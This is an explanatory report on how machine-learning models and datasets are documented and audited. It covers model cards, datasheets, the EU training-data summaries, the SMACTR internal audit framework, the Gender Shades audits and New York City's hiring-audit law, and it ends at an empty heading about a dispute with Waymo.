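In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) rated 132 documents for published models. Publishers had presented most of these documents as model cards. Only about a third mentioned uses to avoid, and about a third discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than a tenth backed up the discussion of ethics with measurements. The raters checked only whether the information was there, not whether it was correct.

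One card from Salesforce, a business software company, addressed ethics by stating that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Hardt and colleagues had explained in 2016 why this is not enough. A developer can include much more detail when the limits are technical. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, gives the exact image size the model needs and warns that the model may miss objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden.

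In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß (2025) examined 26 AI ethics guidelines, ten model cards and three earlier surveys of cards. Puhlfürß concluded that developers concentrate on what a model can do and how reliable it is, and neglect fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

### FactSheets and ABOUT ML

IBM researchers proposed a competing format, FactSheets, in August 2018, two months before the draft of the model cards paper. They borrowed the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that a product meets certain standards. A FactSheet covers a whole AI system rather than just one component, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). This broader scope suits a company that buys a finished service, which may combine several models. It also means the document takes more work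 to write and keep up to date, as Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, started ABOUT ML in 2019 to develop shared guidance rather than another template. The project aimed to combine ideas from model cards, FactSheets and datasheets into advice for documenting a system from design to use.

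Later proposals are often much longer. Yang and colleagues, for example, collected 217 separate pieces of information from the documentation of 240 popular AI projects and arranged them in eight modules. They also set a score for how much documentation is enough, because existing cards are hard to compare. Their system might make omissions easier to spot, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made the original card attractive.

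### Do templates and tools change what developers write?

Bhat and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with DocML, an add-on they built for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns the writer about empty sections before export. It also connects sections of the card to the code they describe.

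The researchers recruited 16 people who had shared a machine-learning model before and told all of them about the model cards proposal. Half then worked with DocML and half without it. Each participant received a poor, incomplete card and had about 40 minutes to choose a model and complete its documentation, then build a new model and update the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input. None of the eight without it did, although they had just learned about the proposal. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, a random split would have put all three in the same group one time in five.

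DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers planted three errors in the card everyone received, giving each group 24 chances to correct one. The group with DocML made nine corrections and the group without it made ten. The tool did help people keep the card consistent with the notes in their code, which matters because a card has to be updated as the model changes. The experiment was too short to show whether that benefit would last.

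Language models can now help write model cards. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested two tools on 48 popular Hugging Face models, using the template by Mitchell and colleagues with two added sections. One tool rearranges an existing card and writes "Not available" in any section it can't fill, which makes gaps easy to see. It misplaced content in only 1.9% of sections, but the typical card lost 4.5% of its individual facts.

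The other tool generates a new card from a model's files and any research paper about the model. About 54% of its cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. Its text resembled the original cards least in sections that require judgment, such as caveats and recommendations. The research paper was by far the most useful input.

Newer language models will probably make fewer mistakes, but if the developers never measured errors for older men, a tool can't find that result in their files. This kind of automation could produce many more cards that look complete without increasing disaggregated evaluation.

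### Do cards change what readers understand and choose?

Some readers struggle with information much more basic than error rates. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 experts and then 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no formal training in the field. They showed the analysts a Hugging Face card for a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Almost half of them could not correctly explain what the model did. One analyst expected to "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if the information took effort to find.

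The analysts then tried an interactive version, with plainer language, charts, warnings about small samples and a box for testing their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. But everyone saw the ordinary card first, so they already knew something about the model before they reached the interactive one. The ordinary card was also a typical example from Hugging Face, not an example of good practice, so the study shows more about how cards are written in practice than about the original design.

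Even the interactive card did little to encourage discussion of ethics. It included results for groups protected by US law and sample sentences about sensitive attributes, but only four analysts thought these features could prompt a discussion. One analyst had read "bias" as a technical term meaning that a model fits its training data too closely. Another asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended.

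In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied whether better information about risks affects people's choices. Their tool collects risks from the cards of similar models and from a database of real AI incidents, and a language model then adapts them to the model in question. The resulting report ranks the risks, links them to particular uses and suggests ways to reduce them.

In a first study, 50 developers read the risk sections of an ordinary model card and a RiskRAG report, and wrote an email asking their manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. About 74% preferred the RiskRAG report. On a five-point scale, they gave it 4.1 for offering clear ways to reduce risks, compared with 3.1 for the card.

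The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each participant first used only a short description to choose between two models for a task such as describing news photos. They then read about a real incident, such as Google's "gorillas" error, along with either ordinary risk sections or RiskRAG reports for both models. After reading, they could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with each type of document.

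Developers changed their choice 76% of the time with the ordinary cards and 82% of the time with RiskRAG. Participants read about the incident at the same time, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of the ordinary cards. The researchers had picked models of similar quality, so a changed choice was not necessarily a better one.

The clearest benefit was that developers and designers explained their choices significantly better with RiskRAG, as graded by three of the tool's creators. Media professionals improved too, but not by a statistically significant amount. Rao and colleagues also say RiskRAG reports made people more cautious. Confidence fell more after a RiskRAG report than after an ordinary card, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three groups.

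A short document can be more useful than a detailed one. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), participants worked with either a short card or a longer report about the risks and benefits of a use of AI. Those with the card finished faster on average and did better work. Developers rated the card's usability at 67 out of 100, against 59 for the report, though some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The study was about uses of AI rather than individual models, but it supports the original decision to keep model cards to a page or two. Together with RiskRAG, it suggests that readers benefit more from specific, well-organised information than from length.

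In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The new cards were moderately correlated with a rise in weekly downloads. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped for this kind of incentive, which would give developers who want their models used a reason to write good cards. But download counts don't indicate whether the new users chose a model that suited their purpose or read the section on its limits.

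## Documenting the data behind a model

A model card has room for only a few lines about training data. In 2018, two groups of researchers proposed fuller documentation for datasets, and Google researchers later adapted the idea. Since August 2025, EU law has required a public summary of the data behind many new AI models.

### Datasheets for Datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its format from electronics, where a datasheet lists a component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because a small variation in one part can seriously affect a whole system. No real capacitor behaves exactly like the ideal one in a textbook, for example, and how much the difference matters depends on the circuit. The researchers argued that a bias in a dataset can spread through a machine-learning system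 much as the effects of a faulty capacitor spread through a circuit.

The analogy with electronics is limited. Close to 20,000 experts help write international electronics standards, which include agreed tests, but datasets had no equivalent. Gebru and her co-authors acknowledge that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains.

Their template has about 50 questions in seven groups:

- Motivation: why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it.
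- Composition: what it contains, its known errors, which groups of people appear in it and whether anyone could identify them.
- Collection process: how and when the creators gathered the data, what they paid the people who did the work, and whether the people in the data consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling: what the creators changed and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses: what people have done with the dataset, what else it could be good for and what to avoid.
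- Distribution: who can have it, and under what licence or other restrictions.
- Maintenance: who looks after it, how they correct errors and what happens to old versions.

Gebru and colleagues recommended that creators read all the questions before collecting data, while they could still change their plans. They also opposed automating the answers, because they wanted creators to reflect on their choices.

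Four of the seven authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the other three, including Gebru, did much of the work while there. They tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but teams tended to avoid it, so the authors moved those questions into the sections on each stage of the work. Model cards still have a separate ethics section, which many developers leave out.

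### Data Statements

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman of the University of Washington dealt only with collections of speech and text. They wanted much more information about the people whose words were collected, including their age, gender, race, native language and social class. They asked for the same information about annotators, the people who label the data, because background affects how someone interprets a sentence. They also wanted a precise description of the language, such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California".

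A datasheet covers any kind of data, so its questions are more general than a data statement's. It records which groups appear in a dataset, but not the backgrounds of the people who labeled it. A data statement, however, has no set questions about consent, maintenance or uses to avoid.

Bender and Friedman illustrate the value of these details with an imaginary hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts an American system for spotting disease outbreaks from tweets. The system works badly because one component, trained on edited American and British text, classifies most local tweets as "not English" and discards them. With a data statement for that component, the hospital's staff could have seen the risk before they installed the system.

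The researchers estimated that a statement takes two to three hours to write if the information is at hand. They also proposed a 60-to-100-word version for every paper that uses a dataset. They worried that if journals required statements, researchers might stick to old datasets so they could copy the existing text.

### A document for each stage

Several members of the Ethical AI team helped write *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020). The paper compares datasets to infrastructure, which people depend on but rarely think about until it breaks. Machine-learning conferences reward new algorithms far more than careful data work, so few people document datasets well, and poor documentation makes data work even easier to overlook.

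Software engineers had faced a similar problem, and Hutchinson and colleagues borrowed their solution, a separate document for each stage of a project:

| Stage | Document | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements specification | Who needs the data, for what, and what properties it must have |
| Design | Design document | Why existing datasets won't do, and the trade-offs in the new one |
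| Implementation | Diary | How the team carried out the design, and what went wrong |
| Testing | Testing report | Whether the data meets the requirements and is safe to use |
| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | How the team will find and fix errors and outdated data |

Each document has a named owner, so that someone remains responsible when many people work on a dataset. The testers also look for harms nobody anticipated, such as privacy leaks and stereotypes. Under this approach, a team that lacks the resources to maintain a dataset and can't accept the risk of neglecting it should not create it.

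This is more demanding than a datasheet. The order of the documents makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards, but there are five documents to write instead of one. According to the paper, careful data work in this field is often unpaid and done on top of other duties.

### Data Cards at Google

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes Google teams' attempts to document their datasets. Over two years, the researchers helped 12 teams write 22 cards. Zaldivar had co-written the model cards paper and Kjartansson the life-cycle proposal, so this line of work continued at Google after Gebru and Mitchell left.

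The template covers 31 themes, with questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive attributes such as race or religion, the writer first states whether the dataset includes any, then whether the team collected each one deliberately, and finally why each is included and how it might affect the dataset's use. Writers found the last type of question hardest because they had to explain decisions nobody had written down, but the answers helped readers assess risks.

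Writers often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, and copied its mistakes too. This was close to what Bender and Friedman had feared. Some writers deleted questions that later turned out to matter, and some put "N/A" when they were unsure. When the researchers asked 30 experts at the company for examples of excellent documentation, the experts could think of many bad examples but no excellent ones.

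The cards were most useful when they started a conversation. One team had labeled people in 30,000 images by apparent age and gender, and its card showed that almost 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Internal reviewers could not tell whether this was a problem. Many of the people appeared too small in the images to judge their age, and the team added an explanation and charts to the card.

Another team spent about 20 hours on a card for a set of biographies used to test translation. Writing the card delayed the project and made the team rethink parts of the dataset, which they had already built. Some comments on the card were about the dataset itself and would have been more useful while the team was designing it. This supports the earlier advice to start documentation before collecting data.

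Pushkarna and colleagues call their evidence "qualitative and anecdotal", and they did not compare these teams with others that wrote no cards. Some Google employees who came across finished cards wrote their own without being asked, but the paper doesn't report how many.

### What published datasets come with

Outside Google, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked 100 popular datasets on four websites against a list based mainly on the datasheet questions. It covered only the pages where people download the data. Of these pages, 95 described earlier uses of the dataset, but only two mentioned uses to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, two came with information about consent, and none had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it.

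Every Kaggle page in the sample had summary statistics and no Hugging Face page did, because Kaggle builds them into its pages. Websites that host datasets may therefore influence documentation more than researchers who propose templates do.

Hugging Face offers a template for dataset cards. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that in March 2023 only 30.9% of the site's 24,065 datasets had a non-empty card, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five main sections filled in. The section on social impact, bias and limitations made up 2.1% of the text in those cards, compared with 36.2% for the general description.

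People who download a model often can't find out which datasets went into it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated lists of components for about 98,000 Hugging Face models. Only 39% of the lists included any information about datasets. The share was 65% for models with a link to a research paper and 35% for the rest, which suggests that academic habits improve documentation.

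### Reasons for silence about training data

Gebru and her co-authors warned from the start that a datasheet could expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. Both concerns became more serious as developers trained language models on text from across the web. Legal risk, especially over copyright, discourages developers from disclosing their data, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists two other reasons for not disclosing it, which are protecting trade secrets and stopping competitors from copying a model.

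These reasons are partly legitimate, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that silence can also hide the use of unlicensed work. Outsiders can't tell when it does. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey for a British government impact assessment in which 22% of artists reported that developers had trained AI on their work and 63% were unsure. British law does not require developers to tell artists whether they have used their work.

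### The EU's training-content summaries

The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) set out the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The summary is due by the day a model is sold or otherwise released in the EU, according to *Just in time*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. The rule took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce it starting a year later. For models already on the market when the rule took effect, developers have until August 2027 and may leave out details they can't reasonably recover if they explain why, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

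Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 with a model card that only briefly described the data, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* noted. The first version of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated July 2, 2026, more than seven months after the deadline. Google released Gemma 4, a family of openly available models, in April 2026, but its summary is dated July 31, two days before enforcement began.

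Google links to the summaries from its Transparency Report hub. The two are nearly identical, and their main answers are brief:

| Information required | Google's answer |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | No names, only sectors such as education, government, law and research |
| Private datasets from other companies | No names; subjects include science and mathematics |
| Main website domains crawled | No domains, only the same four sectors |
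| User data | Data from Google products, such as chats with Gemini Apps |
| AI-generated data | Output from Gemini 3 models, and possibly from internal models |
| Latest date of data collection | A "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 |

The answer about user data is the most informative, since many people may not know that Google trains models on their chats. Google doesn't name its private datasets, and the template requires names only for those that are already publicly known. Developers also report size only as one of three broad ranges, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

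The date in the summary is misleading. Google trained Gemma 4 partly on material generated by Gemini 3, which had a cut-off of January 2025, so that material must be newer than the date given.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades developers' public summaries of training content, using the method in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). In AIAL's assessment *Gemma 4* (2026), Google's summary scored 60% for transparency and 54% for usefulness, but its section on public datasets scored 7% for transparency and zero for usefulness. Other developers also left gaps. In August 2026, none of the developers had listed the websites they crawled, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

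Some smaller developers do much better. The French company Pleias gets top marks in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of summaries. Pleias trains on openly licensed and public-domain text, so it has less to fear from copyright owners. By early December 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries and judged that another 46 models lacked one, including 14 from Google. The count is debatable because one of the 14 appears to be Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google's Gemini 3 summary covers by name. AIAL objects to summaries that cover a whole model family because they can hide differences in how a company trained each model.

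### Three datasheet questions for Gemini 3

The Gemini 3 summary answers some of the questions in a datasheet better than others. One question in a datasheet is whether the developers cleaned or otherwise processed the data. Google reports that it removed duplicates, filtered for safety and quality, and obeyed robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers which pages to avoid. But Google says only that the process "may also involve" filtering out pornographic, violent or illegal material, so a reader can't be sure that it did this for Gemini 3.

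A datasheet would also record whether people consented to the use of their data, including the exact wording that users agreed to. For users of its products, Google cites its terms of service, its privacy policy and consent "where legally required". The summary does not mention consent from people who wrote or appear in the pages Google crawled. Website owners can use a setting called Google-Extended to keep their content out of Gemini's training data, but people who post comments on those sites cannot use it.

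A datasheet also records which groups of people appear in the data and in what proportions. Google gives no such figures, although Mitchell and colleagues had recommended them as the minimum disclosure for confidential training data. It states only that the languages include the EU's official ones and are "representative of the internet in general". Google may not know the age or gender of the people behind crawled pages, a difficulty that Gebru and colleagues foresaw. It could, however, measure and publish the share of text in each language without identifying any copyrighted works.

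## Auditing a system before and after release

A model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and nobody has to check their work. An audit adds that check. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out a procedure for an internal audit, in which employees outside the team that built a system examine it before launch. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the lead author, had also worked on the model cards paper, and her co-authors included members of the Ethical AI team.

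### The five stages

The researchers call their framework SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document that the audit uses or produces.

| Stage | What the auditors receive | What they do | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The project proposal and the company's ethical principles | Review the system's purpose and look at similar products, with little or no testing | An ethical review and a social impact assessment |
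| Mapping | Existing records and access to the people involved | Interview the builders, chart who does what and start ranking risks | A map of people and components, interview findings and a first list of risks |
| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets and design documents | Look for gaps and get missing documents written | A completed checklist |
| Testing | The ranked risks and the documents | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
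| Reflection | The test results | Compare them with the principles from the first stage | A plan for fixes, a full file of records and a summary report |

The paper illustrates the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X, whose client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. An ethics board still reviews the idea. The board should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

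In the mapping stage, the auditors find that the booth could also fail people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and people whose culture considers smiling inappropriate in a formal photograph. The basic idea of the product would exclude these customers even if the model worked perfectly. The auditors also ask the engineers how they chose their measures of success, such as whether to accept more false positives or more false negatives, because the reasons may not be written down.

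For the third stage, the researchers reuse the smile detector's model card and add a datasheet for CelebA, the dataset behind it. The datasheet shows that 58% of the faces are female but only 22% belong to people over 46. It also lists 86% of the faces as darker-skinned and 14% as lighter-skinned. These two figures are probably reversed, since CelebA consists of celebrity photos, so auditors evidently need to check the documents they collect for errors.

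The auditors then test the detector with pictures designed to confuse it. In the story, the detector works worse for some underrepresented groups, which conflicts with Company X's principle of justice. It also handles face data, which creates a privacy risk. The paper gives no error rates for this imaginary test.

In the last stage, the auditors and engineers agree on changes. They could retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on, and explain on the screen how the booth stores photos. Company X could then approve the product. Another invented client in the paper wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the audit might lead Company X to delay or cancel that project.

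### Ranking risks with numbers

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a safety engineering method for deciding which failures to deal with first. Engineers list the ways a system could fail and the effects of each failure. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. Raji and colleagues recommend the method but don't publish scores, so the photo booth scores below are only illustrative.

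| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera ignores people with unusual smiles | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |
| The booth stores faces without consent | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| The camera often misses men's smiles | 5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |
| The camera goes off when nobody is smiling | 2 | 7 | 2 | 28 |

The first failure ranks highest largely because it is hard to detect. CelebA labels gender, so an ordinary test would reveal the problem with men's smiles, but it doesn't label autism or culture. If the team adds a button for taking the picture by hand, the first failure's severity might drop from 6 to 2 and its product from 240 to 80, which would make consent the most urgent problem.

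The simpler chart in the testing stage combines only likelihood and severity, and sorts risks into high, middle and low. With the scores above, men's smiles would tie for first place at 30 and consent would drop to third at 24, so the order depends on the formula as well as the auditors' judgment.

Multiplying scores can also rank a potentially fatal failure below a moderate one. A rare, easily noticed failure that could kill a child would get 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate problem with three scores of 4 would get 64. Raji and colleagues warn that risk scores capture social and ethical stakes poorly, and suggest that auditors also ask open "what if" questions. They mention the 2008 financial crisis, which critics say risk-based governance failed to anticipate.

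### What the framework took from other industries

FMEA and the design checklist came from aviation and aerospace. The ethics board came from biomedical research, and the design history file, a single collection of records showing how a product was developed, came from medical device makers. The researchers borrowed from finance the idea of an internal auditor who can see any record and question anyone in the company.

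The researchers acknowledge that AI companies don't work much like these industries. Aircraft makers write detailed requirements and document each step, whereas AI teams work in short cycles and may have no written requirements to audit against. A small change to the data can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected places, so an audit can quickly go out of date.

A more basic gap is that the framework has no pass mark. Safety engineers usually define a level of risk that they will tolerate, but the framework doesn't define, for example, how close a model's error rates for different groups have to be. It also doesn't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit.

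Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit", and worry that audits could become a way to manage the company's reputation. In aviation and finance, internal audits are one part of a larger system of required checks, but an AI company in 2020 had few such requirements to meet. The auditors could present their findings to the company's leaders, but the framework gave them no veto over a launch.

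### Gender Shades

Outside auditors, unlike internal ones, usually can't see the training data or examine a product before launch, but they can publish results that a company would rather keep private. Some test by invitation, including those who check Gemini for severe risks. The best-known audit of face analysis, however, needed only the access that any software developer could get.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that guessed a person's gender from a photo: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Google did not have a public gender classifier at the time. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist set the final skin-type labels on a six-point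 scale, which the researchers divided into three lighter and three darker types.

The table gives the share of each group that the services misclassified in April and May 2017:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

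(The paper describes these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, but they only add up to the totals if they are plain shares of each group.)

Microsoft's service was almost 94% accurate overall but wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five, a problem the overall figure would have obscured. Testing by sex or skin type alone would also have understated the problem. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, and nearly all of those it misclassified were women. The test set had about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to rule out chance as an explanation for gaps this large.

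Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poor photographs could explain the differences in error rates, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and covered the widest range of skin types, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women, for whom its error rate was 23.8%. The researchers expected more errors on everyday photos, because official portraits have good poses and lighting. Their labels and those of the services covered only two genders, so the audit didn't measure how the services treated people who fit neither label.

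### Did naming companies make them improve?

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and the small face recognition firm Kairos, neither of which Gender Shades had named.

| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
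| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. The new versions improved most for darker-skinned women and also made fewer errors overall, so the companies didn't have to trade accuracy for fairness. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the named companies had a year earlier.

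This shows that companies could fix much of the problem quickly once they tried. It is weaker evidence that publicity made them try, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. The study can't show whether Kairos misclassified 40% of darker-skinned women that year, and so improved as much as IBM without being named, or had a rate of 22.5% all along and didn't improve.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. They chose Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the publicity had reached it too. The named companies had also received the results privately in December 2017, nearly two months before the first press coverage. IBM released a new version in 66 days and had probably started work before the results were public. Private notice, the prospect of bad press and competition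 between the named companies could all have contributed.

IBM's and Microsoft's own statements are better evidence of cause, since both companies referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Those references, the timing and the large gains for the group the audit had highlighted make it likely that the audit sped up the work. How much of the effect came from publicity is unknown.

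The retest also showed why outsiders should check a company's figures. IBM reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only cases where its system was at least 99% confident.

Better results on this test don't guarantee that a product works better elsewhere. The companies might have tuned their systems to similar portraits, and guessing gender is different from recognising a person. A later US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM tried to fix the problem by building a more varied dataset, but it used photos from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help train face recognition.

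Both studies came from outside Google. Gebru worked on the first before she joined the company, and MIT lists the second under its Center for Civic Media. Raji later led the paper on internal audits.

### Who carries out audits?

The SMACTR paper shows how an audit could run and provides templates for one, but Company X and its clients are invented, so the paper isn't evidence that any company has completed all five stages. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company uses the framework, because an internal audit report goes to the product team and the company's leaders, who don't have to publish it.

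New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli found in 2025 that none of the state agencies he reviewed regularly audited their AI for accuracy, bias or reliability, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. Only the Department of Motor Vehicles had its own policies for overseeing AI, and it exempted its facial recognition system from them.

There is much more public evidence about audits of hiring software because of New York City's Local Law 144. The law passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, making the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit every year, publish it and tell applicants about the tool. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement for frontier developers, which starts in 2028.

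The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two. If the tool advances 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 35 / 50, or 0.70. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

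### What happened under New York's law

In late 2023, 155 students looked for audits on employers' websites, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results for 391 employers. Eighteen had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice for applicants, and 11 had posted both.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer is covered only if it relies on a tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and of the 26 that answered a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may not have used such software. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment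 agency, is therefore wrong to call all 391 "covered employers". *Null Compliance* uses its title as the term for this situation, in which a missing audit may or may not be a violation.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had removed a report with two ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search.

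Employers have a strong reason to withhold a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, while published evidence of discrimination could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones, although the study could not prove it. Small samples were a problem here too. Many published audits left out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, as the city's rules allow, which removed a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

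The city has also done little to enforce the law. Enforcement relies on complaints, and applicants who don't know a tool was used can't complain about it. In December 2025, DiNapoli's office called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city agency in charge has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

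### What an independent audit can miss

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily more informative ones. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and concluded that the audits were incomplete evaluations of bias. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing firm, reached a similar view in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They built software to run the required tests and found problems with the reliability of the data, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself.

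The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify how auditors should get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect, or whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process.

The Barcelona audit shows how much that last choice can matter. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, for an impact ratio of about 0.93. An auditor who looked only at those totals would have found no significant disparity. *Applied and Filtered* followed applicants through each step, from the wording of vacancies and the keywords staff chose to employers' final selection, and found five disparities. The ratio was 0.79 for shortlisting to jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs, both below the four-fifths threshold.

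This is one agency in another country, and the researchers compared their work with a hypothetical New York audit. The rules also allow an auditor in New York to choose a wider scope. But the employer pays for the audit, and a wider one costs more and is more likely to find something wrong.

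## What the team could and could not change inside Google

Like the auditors in Raji and colleagues' framework, the Ethical AI team had no veto over product launches. It could advise product teams, publish research and lobby executives, but all three depended on other people's agreement.

### Advice that product teams could ignore

Product teams decided whether to consult the team and whether to follow its advice. Simonite reports that Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself because Google did not regularly provide engineers for this work. She also asked colleagues to say "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition" because she considered it more accurate. They resisted until her team brought in people two levels higher, she told Bloomberg.

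The team could also miss important discussions. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. A product manager led the discussion of ethics.

Ethics reviews remained optional after the team's founders left. Blake Lemoine, who had written the adversarial training paper with Mitchell and Zhang, still worked on responsible AI at Google in 2022. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details*, he said other divisions did not have to get ethics reviews from his. He said YouTube and Safe Search were exceptions that did ask for reviews, because they hear from customers when something goes wrong.

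### The dispute with Waymo

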